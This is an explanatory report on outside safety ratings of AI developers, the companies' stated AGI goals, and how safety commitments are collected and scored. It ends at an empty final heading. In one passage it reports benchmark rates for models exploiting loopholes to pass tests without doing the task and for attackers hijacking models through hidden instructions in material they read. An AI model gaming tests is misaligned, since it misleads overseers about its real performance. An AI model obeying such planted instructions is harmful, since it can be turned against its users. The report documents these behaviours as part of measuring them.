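# Third-party ratings of AI developers: stated AGI goals, safety commitments and how they are scored

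## What safety ratings of AI developers are and who issues them

A safety rating of an AI developer is a grade or score that an outside body publishes for how the company manages the risks of the AI it builds. Most raters are non-profit organisations or university groups. They have no legal power over the companies and need no permission to grade them. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains letter grades that a panel of seven experts gave nine companies for their safety practices. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave percentage scores to the written safety policies of twelve companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management.

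### Terms

A developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models itself, such as OpenAI, which trains the GPT models behind ChatGPT. The term excludes companies that only use others' models, such as a bank that rents one to answer customers' letters. Some developers say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though companies set the threshold differently. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field.

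A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and xAI's is the Risk Management Framework.

Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model that trigger stronger safeguards. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, according to the excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research organisation that tests AI models and compares the companies' policies.

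A pause commitment is a company's promise to stop developing or releasing a model if those safeguards are not ready. Meta, for example, wrote that it would stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and it could not mitigate the risk. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting release, while Magic and Nvidia had them only for halting development. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

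A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a company publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. It covers one product, unlike a framework, which is a standing policy. For example, it might report how much help the model gave when testers asked it to plan a cyberattack, and what the company did about the result.

### The Seoul commitments

Companies began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish such frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies, according to the 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The other thirteen had until the next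 summit, in France in February 2025, to publish theirs.

The signatories made eight numbered commitments, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to assess the risks of their most capable models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. They had to describe how they would choose safeguards to keep risks below the thresholds and what they would do if a model exceeded them. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below the thresholds, they would not develop or release it. For accountability, they agreed to assign responsibility and resources internally, report publicly on how they were carrying out the commitments, and explain what part, if any,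 outsiders play in checking them.

That list is fairly demanding, but it is voluntary and leaves the companies a lot of room. Each company sets its own thresholds, with government input "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may withhold sensitive commercial information where the harm of publishing it would outweigh the benefit to society. It may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons.

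Four more companies signed after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. When Stelling and colleagues assessed them, twelve had published a framework and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers the other two signatories, IBM and Samsung. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had no framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (the current name of Zhipu) to publish a full framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework by the time of SaferAI's assessment.

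A company can have a framework and still not have kept its promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original signatories shortly after the deadline and found that most, including Meta and xAI, had failed to meet at least one part of their commitments.

### Why outsiders rate developers

No regulator enforces a purely voluntary safety commitment, so any outside group that checks one does so by choice. Governments have begun to attach legal duties to some of these commitments. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House had set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for leading developers to hire external safety auditors. Outside ratings began before governments took these steps, when hardly anyone else was comparing the companies in public.

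AI developers hold most of the evidence that raters need. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that public data on how safely models behave comes largely from the developers' own tests. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, the files that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on this protection. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little. Raters can still penalize nondisclosure, as SaferAI does by giving a score of zero to any practice that a company's framework does not mention.

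Then there is the reading. Stelling and colleagues went through more than a hundred pages of frameworks and wrote over 100,000 words to justify their scores and suggest improvements. Length is the smaller problem, because the passages do not line up even where companies address the same danger. Take weapons of mass destruction, using the excerpts that METR collected:

- Anthropic set its lower threshold at significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
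- OpenAI also has novices in mind, but measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021.
- Google DeepMind looks for additional expected harm "at severe scale" from actors with low to medium resources, compared with a world without generative AI.
- Microsoft sorts models into four levels, from low to critical, according to how skilled the user is and whether the threat is a known or a novel one.

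Comparing these passages does not show which of the four companies would act first as its models grew more dangerous. Other frameworks cover entirely different threats. For Cohere, METR lists malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

Raters also hope to change what companies do. Stelling and colleagues argue that once one company has committed to a measure, it is harder for competitors to call it impractical. They also argue that companies respond to public evaluation when it could affect their standing with recruits or regulators. They acknowledge that a company may write strong commitments mainly to help its reputation.

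### The main ratings since 2023

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose. The first edition came out in October 2023, and others followed in May 2024 and December 2025. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman scores companies' efforts to avert catastrophic risks on his website AI Lab Watch, which he last updated in September 2025. SaferAI issued its first ratings in 2024 and updated them as recently as July 2026, by which time they covered only safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute published its first AI Safety Index in November 2024 and further editions in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026.

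These raters are not fully independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, though the institute's own reviewers do the grading. Part of its record of safety research comes from AI Lab Watch. Both the institute and SaferAI are also active in the field they assess. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which then came third of twelve in SaferAI's scores. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in their paper.

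### From company to score

Every rating goes through four steps: the rater chooses companies, gathers evidence, scores it and combines the scores.

The choice of companies affects the outcome. The Future of Life Institute started from a public leaderboard of model capability dated 11 April 2026, considered which companies were still investing in new frontier models, and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Stelling and colleagues took the companies that had published a framework under the Seoul commitments. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are in both groups. A company with no framework is left out of SaferAI's comparison but receives a low grade in the institute's broader index. Mistral, which makes open models that users can download and modify, has no framework and came last in the July 2026 index. It told AFP, in a story NDTV published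 as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, that the institute's method did not suit its approach.

Raters break "safety" down into items small enough to look up. The Future of Life Institute calls these indicators and used 37 in 2026, including whether a company's whistleblowing policy is public. SaferAI scores 65 criteria separately. Raters take their evidence from public documents, and the institute also uses companies' answers to a questionnaire. Raters also set a cut-off date, after which they consider no new information. The institute's was 3 June 2026 for an index published in July. Stelling and colleagues closed their assessment before Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, so their score for Anthropic applies to the version from May 2025.

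Judgement is most visible in the scoring. The institute's reviewers read the evidence for a whole domain, such as risk assessment, that groups several indicators. They give the domain one letter grade, with each reviewer deciding what matters most. SaferAI's researchers instead score each criterion from 0 to 100% against a written checklist. This leaves less room for judgement, but Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree over whether a passage has "partially" addressed a criterion, which earns 25%, or "moderately" addressed it, which earns 50%.

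Both raters then average their scores, so good marks in one area can make up for bad marks in another. In the July 2026 index, Anthropic's overall C+ included a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for preparing for the extreme risks of future systems.

### Promises, disclosure and tested behaviour

Raters of AI developers' "safety" can grade what a company promises, what it discloses, or what its models do in tests, so two safety ratings can measure different things.

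SaferAI now rates the commitments companies make in their safety frameworks. In 2024 it considered everything a company made public, including system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the scope to frameworks, partly because large companies publish more than small ones, and partly because a framework commits a company to a continuing practice, while a paper may describe something it did once. In 2022, for instance, Anthropic described having testers attack its models in an open-ended way to find unexpected faults. If its current framework does not mention the practice, a rater cannot know whether Anthropic still does it. As a result, a company with careful but undocumented routines scores badly.

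Stanford's index measures disclosure, which is what a company tells the public about its models and its conduct. A company's disclosures may not match its promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card. A rater of promises would credit xAI with the commitment even though a rater of disclosure would mark the card as missing. A company can also fully disclose that its model performed badly.

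Rating tested behaviour requires running the models. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker in December 2026 that covers 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests. One measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another measures how often attackers can take over a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 2.3%. Each result applies to one model on one test, so rating a company requires a further step. The Future of Life Institute treats benchmark results as a floor, because benchmarks largely miss harms such as chatbots' alleged part in users' suicides.

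The institute grades all three, partly in separate domains. Safety Frameworks covers written policies, and Information Sharing mostly covers disclosure. Current Harms is based largely on benchmark results, but also covers matters such as privacy and military use. In July 2026, Meta received a C- for Safety Frameworks and a D- for Current Harms. Alibaba Cloud, which had published no framework, received a D- for Safety Frameworks and a C- for Current Harms.

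## Which companies say they are building AGI

Researchers sometimes group AI developers by their stated goals, because the precautions a company needs depend partly on what it is trying to build. A developer that wants a better customer-service assistant needs fewer than one that wants a system more capable than its own staff. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of expert opinion, defines "AGI labs" as organisations that "have the stated goal of building AGI". Applying this definition takes some care, because companies disagree on what AGI is, and how binding a stated goal is depends heavily on where the company states it.

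### Where companies state their goals

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating the most capable AI, cites evidence in a footnote that several developers describe AGI as their goal. The evidence includes OpenAI's charter, a blog post by its chief executive Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's description of itself on its website, an essay by Anthropic, and news articles about the heads of Google DeepMind and Meta. All of this is evidence of what the companies want, but some of these statements would be much harder for them to go back on than others.

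A contract binds a company most firmly, because the other party can sue. When OpenAI announced its partnership with Microsoft, it said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. Willison pointed out that if an agreement depends on whether AGI has arrived, the parties need a way to tell. The newsletter Tech Trenches, citing TechCrunch's account of reporting by The Information, says a 2023 contract tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. This account is third-hand and should be treated with some caution, but if it is right, OpenAI once accepted a legal definition of AGI that was not directly based on what a system can do. Under an amended deal of April 2026, OpenAI reportedly can no longer use AGI as a way to stop sharing revenue with Microsoft.

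A charter or mission statement binds a company more if it is written into the company's legal articles, which directors have to follow, than if it only appears on a website. In its charter, OpenAI writes that it "will attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", but that it will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to do so. OpenAI also promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and names no outsider to decide when the promise applies.

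A company that misleads investors in its filings to financial regulators risks fines and lawsuits, so a goal stated in one is probably a fair description of its current plans. The company can still drop the goal a year later if it tells investors. Private companies file much less, so filings are a more useful source on Meta or Alibaba than on a start-up.

An official announcement is weaker than either, since the company can replace it at any time, but someone senior has at least approved the wording. A leader's remark in an interview may be unprepared or express a personal hope. Job advertisements commit a company least, since a recruiter may use the term AGI to attract candidates and the advertisement disappears once someone takes the job. They can still reveal that a company has a team working on AGI.

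The date of a statement matters too. OpenAI first published its charter in April 2018 and still had it on its website in August 2026. Willison found that the wording had not changed since at least March 2019. During that period, Tech Trenches reports, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". OpenAI then published new principles in April 2026, which Euronews (2026) reported gave AGI less emphasis than the charter did. But on 8 June, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) repeated the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and listed "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" as one of three current goals. A reader who relied only on the April principles might have concluded that OpenAI was losing interest in AGI.

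### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

In two surveys, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to find every active AGI project in the world. The first, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), counted 45 projects in 30 countries. Baum went through 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings and two online lists. He also searched Google and Google Scholar by keyword, drew on his own knowledge, and followed up leads.

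Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the survey in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* and counted 72 projects in 37 countries. This was 60% more projects than the 2017 survey had found, but nearly all of the increase came from better searching. They had added Crunchbase (a company database), GitHub (a code-sharing site) and suggestions from readers of the first survey. When they used the wider search to recount the projects of 2017, they found 70 in 36 countries. By 2020, 13 of these had stopped and 15 others had joined the list, a net gain of two. The recount probably understates growth a little, because it could include projects that were hidden in 2017 and discovered later, while the 2020 count missed projects that were still hidden.

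A project counted as active if it had published any update, even a blog post, within a three-year window, so one that had disbanded in 2019 still counted in 2020. A project also had to identify itself as an AGI project or do research towards something that people consider AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted attempts to emulate a brain on a computer as AGI projects. They listed many other projects separately because these claimed a focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it.

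Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that did only deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies today's chatbots, unless the projects explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many to examine individually, and including them all would have shown little more than that many people worked on deep learning. This was a reasonable way to keep the survey manageable in 2020. The companies that raters now assess all build their main products with deep learning, so if someone applied the same rule today, whether a company counted would depend largely on whether it said it was building AGI.

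The field has changed a great deal since both surveys, which predate Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. In 2020, the four largest projects were OpenAI, DeepMind and two brain research projects in Lausanne (Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project). About half of all projects were in private companies, and almost half were in the United States. There seems to have been no full count since.

Fitzgerald and colleagues described their total as a lower bound. They searched mainly in English, used only public information, and acknowledged that other researchers might classify the same projects differently. They also noticed that most of the companies did not list profit as a goal, though many presumably wanted it. A company's silence about a goal is therefore weak evidence that it does not have one.

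### What the companies say now

More recent lists are shorter and less systematic. In *Who's Involved?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre names nine companies that he says have explicitly stated that they intend to develop AGI or superintelligence. The page is undated, but it gives GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which places it in early 2025. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute and drew partly on its 2024 survey of companies, so his list is not independent evidence for the institute's claims about those companies.

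The table quotes only OpenAI directly. The other companies' statements come from quotations by Aguirre or the Future of Life Institute, and some may no longer describe the companies' positions.

| Company | Its words | Date | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "We will attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI" | 2018, still online in August 2026 | Charter, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI | "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" | June 2026 | Official announcement, by Altman and Pachocki |
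| Safe Superintelligence | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | By early 2025 | Company statement, in Aguirre |
| DeepSeek | "contribute to our shared AGI goals" | By early 2025 | Post on GitHub, in Aguirre |
| Alibaba | "will propel us closer to achieving AGI" | By early 2025 | Company statement, in Aguirre |
| Google DeepMind | "pushing forward research into general AI, or sometimes called AGI" | By early 2025 | Remark by its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in Aguirre |
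| Meta | "Our long term vision is to build general intelligence" | By early 2025 | Statement reported by CNN, in Aguirre |
| xAI | "The overarching goal of xAI is to build a good AGI" | By early 2025 | Remark by its founder, Elon Musk, in Aguirre |
| Anthropic | "powerful AI" | By early 2025 | Forecast by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Aguirre |
| Mistral | "So I don't believe in AGI" | 2024 | Remark by its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, in the Future of Life Institute's index |

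Hassabis said that pursuing general AI was part of the agreement under which Google bought DeepMind. That would make Google DeepMind's goal a contractual one, at least originally. But the evidence here is his recollection, which is much weaker than the agreement itself would be.

Meta has kept its ambition but changed how it describes it. The statement that CNN reported also included a promise to "responsibly" open source general intelligence, which means publishing its models for others to download. The Future of Life Institute recounts that by July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was writing about "Personal Superintelligence" and warning that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. Meta's AI division is now called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

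Z.ai, called Zhipu AI when Aguirre made his list, is missing from the table because he doesn't quote the company itself. He quotes the *South China Morning Post*, which reported that the company was developing video technology as a pathway to AGI. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, later signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The two positions are compatible, because someone can want AI that matches people across most intellectual work and still think that nobody should yet build something far beyond them.

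Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI are absent from both Aguirre's list and the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, but that doesn't mean they aren't trying to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues included Microsoft's AI research group among the active AGI projects of 2020.

### How the definition changes the list

Most of the quotations in the table contain the term AGI or a similar one, but none defines it. OpenAI defines AGI elsewhere in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* notes that OpenAI has also used a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

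Google DeepMind's safety researchers set a higher bar than OpenAI, which compares AGI with humans in general. According to the Future of Life Institute, they defined AGI in an April 2025 technical report as a system roughly at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. They were deciding which dangers their research should cover, so the company might still claim to have built AGI before reaching that level.

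Aguirre reports that Amodei dislikes the term "AGI" and talks instead about "powerful AI", which could arrive as early as 2026. Aguirre's own interpretation is that many people would consider such a system equivalent to AGI.

Fitzgerald and colleagues used the least demanding definition, under which AGI is AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. It did not have to be as good as a person at any of them, though they noted that people often presume AGI would be highly capable.

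Suppose a model drafts contracts, writes software and analyses accounts better than the average professional, but a person has to approve every step. Fitzgerald and colleagues would call it AGI because it reasons across many domains. It would probably also meet the definition in *Towards best practices*, which requires human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, because it lacks autonomy. It would also fail Google DeepMind's test, which requires 99th-percentile performance, far above that of the average professional. If the reported profit test was real, the model might once have counted as AGI under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, provided it could make enough money.

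OpenAI's use of "AGI" has become hard to follow. Altman and Pachocki want to give everyone a personal AGI, but they also write that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and that people should keep setting the direction. It seems odd to describe a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most paid work as a personal tool, although a person could in principle direct one. In another document, summarised by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI says it used to think of AGI as a single transformative moment but now sees it as continuous progress. The promise in OpenAI's charter depends on judging when a rival is close to AGI, which is harder if AGI doesn't arrive at a particular moment.

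These differences change how many companies make the list. If a company has to mention AGI or general intelligence in its own quoted words, Aguirre's evidence supports six of his nine: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Accepting a newspaper's description adds Z.ai. Counting superintelligence as well adds Safe Superintelligence, the start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. It would be strange to leave that company out, since AI far more capable than the best people would also exceed the level of AGI. Anthropic is the ninth, but only if a forecast of "powerful AI" counts as an aim. Limiting the list to charters and other company statements, without leaders' interviews, would remove Google DeepMind and xAI, at least on the evidence Aguirre gives.

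The press often confuses AGI with superintelligence. Euronews, for example, spelled out AGI as "artificial general superintelligence" in its article on OpenAI's principles. A reader who took that literally would misunderstand what Z.ai's chief executive signed.

### Two hard cases: Anthropic and Mistral

Aguirre introduces his nine companies as having "explicitly stated" their intention, but concedes in Anthropic's entry that Amodei "did not explicitly say that he wants to build" powerful AI. Predicting that a technology will arrive is different from aiming to create it. Judging by the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, the Anthropic essay that *From Principles to Rules* cites, *Core Views on AI Safety*, also leaves open whether Anthropic regards building such AI as its purpose. The essay plans for a world in which very capable AI is coming, and sets out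 what Anthropic would do if making it safe turned out to be easy, hard or impossible. In the last case, Anthropic would provide evidence that current safety methods are insufficient and push for a halt to AI progress.

Anthropic's conduct, however, suggests that it is working towards AGI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute called it "arguably" the leading driver of the race to superintelligence. The institute's reasons were that Anthropic had the strongest model at the time, Mythos, and that it emphasised recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. A company can do both without adopting AGI as a goal, but it is hard to see what else building AGI would require.

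Anthropic therefore counts as an AGI developer if the test is what companies do, but not if it is strictly their stated goals. It is hard to accept leaving Anthropic out, because under the 2020 deep-learning rule it could have stayed off a survey of AGI projects by avoiding the term "AGI", while a much smaller company that used the term freely would have been included. It makes more sense to say that Anthropic is building towards AGI in practice, and to record separately that its chief executive does not describe its aim that way.

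Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has rejected the goal of building AGI. In 2024 he told Business Insider that pursuing it was a "pseudo-religious endeavor" and compared it to creating God, in remarks that the Future of Life Institute quotes. He argued in an earlier interview that the discussion of existential risk was "ill defined", and Le Monde reported in February 2026 that he thought warnings about extreme risks were often "distraction tactics". In his view, some large companies exaggerate the danger so that governments will pass rules that shut out smaller competitors. He was more worried about AI's influence on how people think and vote.

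Only the first of these views bears on Mistral's goal, because a company can want AGI and doubt that it is dangerous. What leaders say about risk is a poor guide to what they are trying to build. Meta said that it was working towards general intelligence while Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until November 2025, made what the institute considered the strongest public case against worrying about existential risk of anyone at a major developer. Musk has warned for more than a decade that AI could be catastrophic, yet he founded a company to build AGI.

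The remaining source is Mensch's statement that he does not believe in AGI. This is fairly weak evidence of what Mistral is working on now, because it is one leader's remark and is more than two years old. Mistral does train general-purpose models, and improving them might lead towards AGI whether or not the company likes the term. But the same could be said of almost any developer, so counting it would make the question of goals pointless. Unlike Anthropic, Mistral is some way behind the most capable models and has an explicit denial on record. On present evidence, it does not belong on a list of companies that say they are building AGI.

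### The assumption in the AI Safety Index

Mistral was one of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026. Among other things, the institute assessed each company's strategy for existential safety, meaning how it would prevent a catastrophe and keep control of AI that matches or exceeds people. The institute's definition of this indicator begins with "The assessed companies aim to develop AGI/superintelligence", but the evidence it gave reviewers includes a statement by Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, that he does not believe in AGI.

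The contradiction arises because the institute chooses companies by model capability, continued investment and region, regardless of their goals. Safe Superintelligence, whose only stated goal is superintelligence, is not in the index and is the only company on Aguirre's list without a model beside its name. The criteria therefore favour companies that have released models, even if they reject the goal, over a company that has declared it but released nothing.

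DeepSeek's goals did play some part in its selection. Its models were outside the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition "in recognition of its sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research". DeepSeek released a new model, V4, after the selection cut-off.

For the first edition of the index, in 2024, the institute chose six companies mainly for their expected ability to build the most powerful models by 2025. It included one of them, Zhipu, so that the index would represent leading companies worldwide. One indicator, "Capability goals", covered the powerful future systems that each company wanted to build, and another covered mission statements. Reviewers could use this evidence to judge each company's ambitions for themselves. In the 2026 edition, the institute dropped both indicators and assumed that all nine companies aim to build AGI.

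There is a good argument that whether a company says it is building AGI should not affect its grades. A model's abilities do not depend on what its maker calls them, and a company that built AGI unintentionally might be less prepared than one that had planned for it. On that view, the institute should ask every leading developer how it would control a system as capable as people, regardless of its chief executive's opinion of AGI. The institute's description of the whole domain supports this reading, because it refers to future AI that could match or exceed human capabilities and does not mention companies' intentions.

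The wording of the strategy indicator supports it less well. The institute writes that the sophistication of a company's strategy "should scale with its stated ambitions and timelines". A reviewer who followed that literally would expect less from Mistral than from OpenAI. But under the published scale for the first edition, a company without a strategy got an F regardless of what it was trying to build. Mistral received an F for existential safety in 2026, as did five other companies, several of which say they want AGI. The institute could remove the inconsistency by dropping the claim about goals and grading every company on its preparedness for highly capable AI, though Mistral would very probably still fail.

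The broad wording has also reached the public. According to Kulp (2025), whose *It's 'kind of jarring'* covered the previous edition, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, believed that "many" of the rated companies were explicitly chasing superintelligence. Mistral was first rated in July 2026. Afterwards, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Tegmark said of AI companies in general: "Despite acknowledging the great risks of artificial superintelligence, they continue racing to build it." This fairly describes xAI but not Mistral, whose chief executive has publicly dismissed both the goal and the danger.

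## How commitments are collected from public documents

Developers make safety promises in frameworks, system cards, blog posts and declarations signed with governments, and some rewrite them several times a year. Before anyone can grade a promise, a collector has to find it, record how firmly the company worded it, and check whether the company kept it. Much of this work is clerical, but small decisions affect the result, such as whether a company that says it "may consider" doing something has made a promise.

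### From a document to a record

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked promises that sixteen companies made to the US government. They began with each company's blog posts, press releases, research papers, model cards, product policies, safety frameworks and bug bounty pages, which offer rewards for reporting flaws. They then wrote a script that asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, what each company had done about each promise since the start of 2023, and reviewed the pages it linked to. They do not claim to have found everything, because companies often take documents down or bury them several layers deep. For safety frameworks, an index such as METR's *Published company policies* saves some of this work, though METR warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing it.

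Companies replace their documents, so a collector saves a dated copy of each one. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Version 3.1, the one METR listed, was replaced after 27 days. Without dated copies, a rater might judge what a company did in 2024 by a promise it made in 2026, or overlook a broken promise because the current document no longer contains it.

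The collector then splits the text into single promises. In one sentence of the White House commitments, companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children. Wang and colleagues split this sentence into four items because a company could do one of these things without the others.

The strength of a promise depends on its wording. "Will" and "must" commit a company. "Aim to" states an intention, and "may consider" leaves the company free to do nothing. "As appropriate", which appears in the Seoul commitments, can follow a firm verb and still let the company decide when the promise applies. The collector also records the condition that triggers the promise and who judges whether that condition holds. Here is how this coding might look for seven passages that METR excerpted in December 2025:

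| Company | Its words | Strength | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "we will stop development" | Firm | A model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Microsoft | "we will pause development and deployment" | Firm | Microsoft identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate |
| Amazon | "we will not deploy the model until" it has further safeguards | Firm | A model crosses a critical threshold and Amazon's safeguards fail its own tests |
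| Naver | "We should only deploy AI systems if those safeguards have proven effective" | Moderate | Naver finds the safeguards effective |
| Google DeepMind | "we aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" | Intention | A model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, and sharing would help safe development |
| Nvidia | "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" | Weak | Undefined |
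| Google DeepMind | "may also consider disclosing information to other external organizations" | None | Google DeepMind's discretion |

In every row, the company judges whether the condition holds. Another passage in the same document can weaken a firm promise. OpenAI promised not to release dangerous models until it had sufficiently minimised the risks, but several pages later it gave its leadership the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". Recording only the first passage would make the promise look firmer than it is. SaferAI uses partial scores to reflect such differences.

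Precise commitments are easier to check than vague ones, but they may still be weak. In the framework that METR excerpted, xAI's condition for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Anyone who ran the test could check this, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

The last step is to look for evidence that the company did what it promised. A promise to publish a document is easy to check by looking for the document. A promise to limit which employees can access the model weights produces no public evidence unless the company describes its controls, and nobody can test a promise to pause until the conditions for pausing are met.

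Sometimes the best evidence of a missed commitment is the company's own disclosure. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) keeps an October 2024 review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy that lists four lapses. It had promised to evaluate its models every three months and had finished the latest round three days late. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step, so they might have underestimated what the model could do. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The delay is public because Anthropic disclosed it, and it could be measured because Anthropic had promised a definite interval rather than "regular" evaluations.

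### Comparisons and trackers

METR's comparison of safety frameworks is the standard reference for what companies have promised. The first edition, from August 2024, covered three companies. The latest edition that METR lists, dated 9 December 2025, covers twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

METR lists which companies' frameworks include each of nine common elements and quotes the relevant passages. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and how they will update the framework. All but Naver cover protecting model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine say when or how often they run evaluations. Only seven say that they try to draw out a model's full abilities during testing; Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia don't. This omission matters because a model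 that refuses dangerous requests can look harmless in a simple test, even though a determined attacker could get past the refusals.

METR records only whether an element is present, without scoring it, so its counts make some promises look more alike than they are. Of the eight companies it lists with conditions for halting development, only six wrote plainly that they would halt or pause: Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Nvidia mentioned only "mechanisms" for pausing. Google DeepMind described when it would consider a model's risk acceptable for further development, and left readers to infer that it would otherwise stop. Readers can see these differences in the passages METR prints, but not in the total of eight.

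The comparison also reflects policies at a single point in time. The December edition uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced eleven weeks later with a version that treats pausing very differently.

Trackers are meant to follow changes to companies' policies as they happen. The Seoul commitments have a fixed list of signatories and a deadline, so the simplest check is whether each company published a framework in time. The Midas Project also compared what companies had published with the individual parts of the commitments, and it tracks changes to their policies. Tracking changes depends on saving the same page repeatedly and comparing the copies, which can reveal deletions the company never announced. It will also turn up many corrected typos, so someone still has to decide which edits matter.

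### Whether companies kept their promises to the White House

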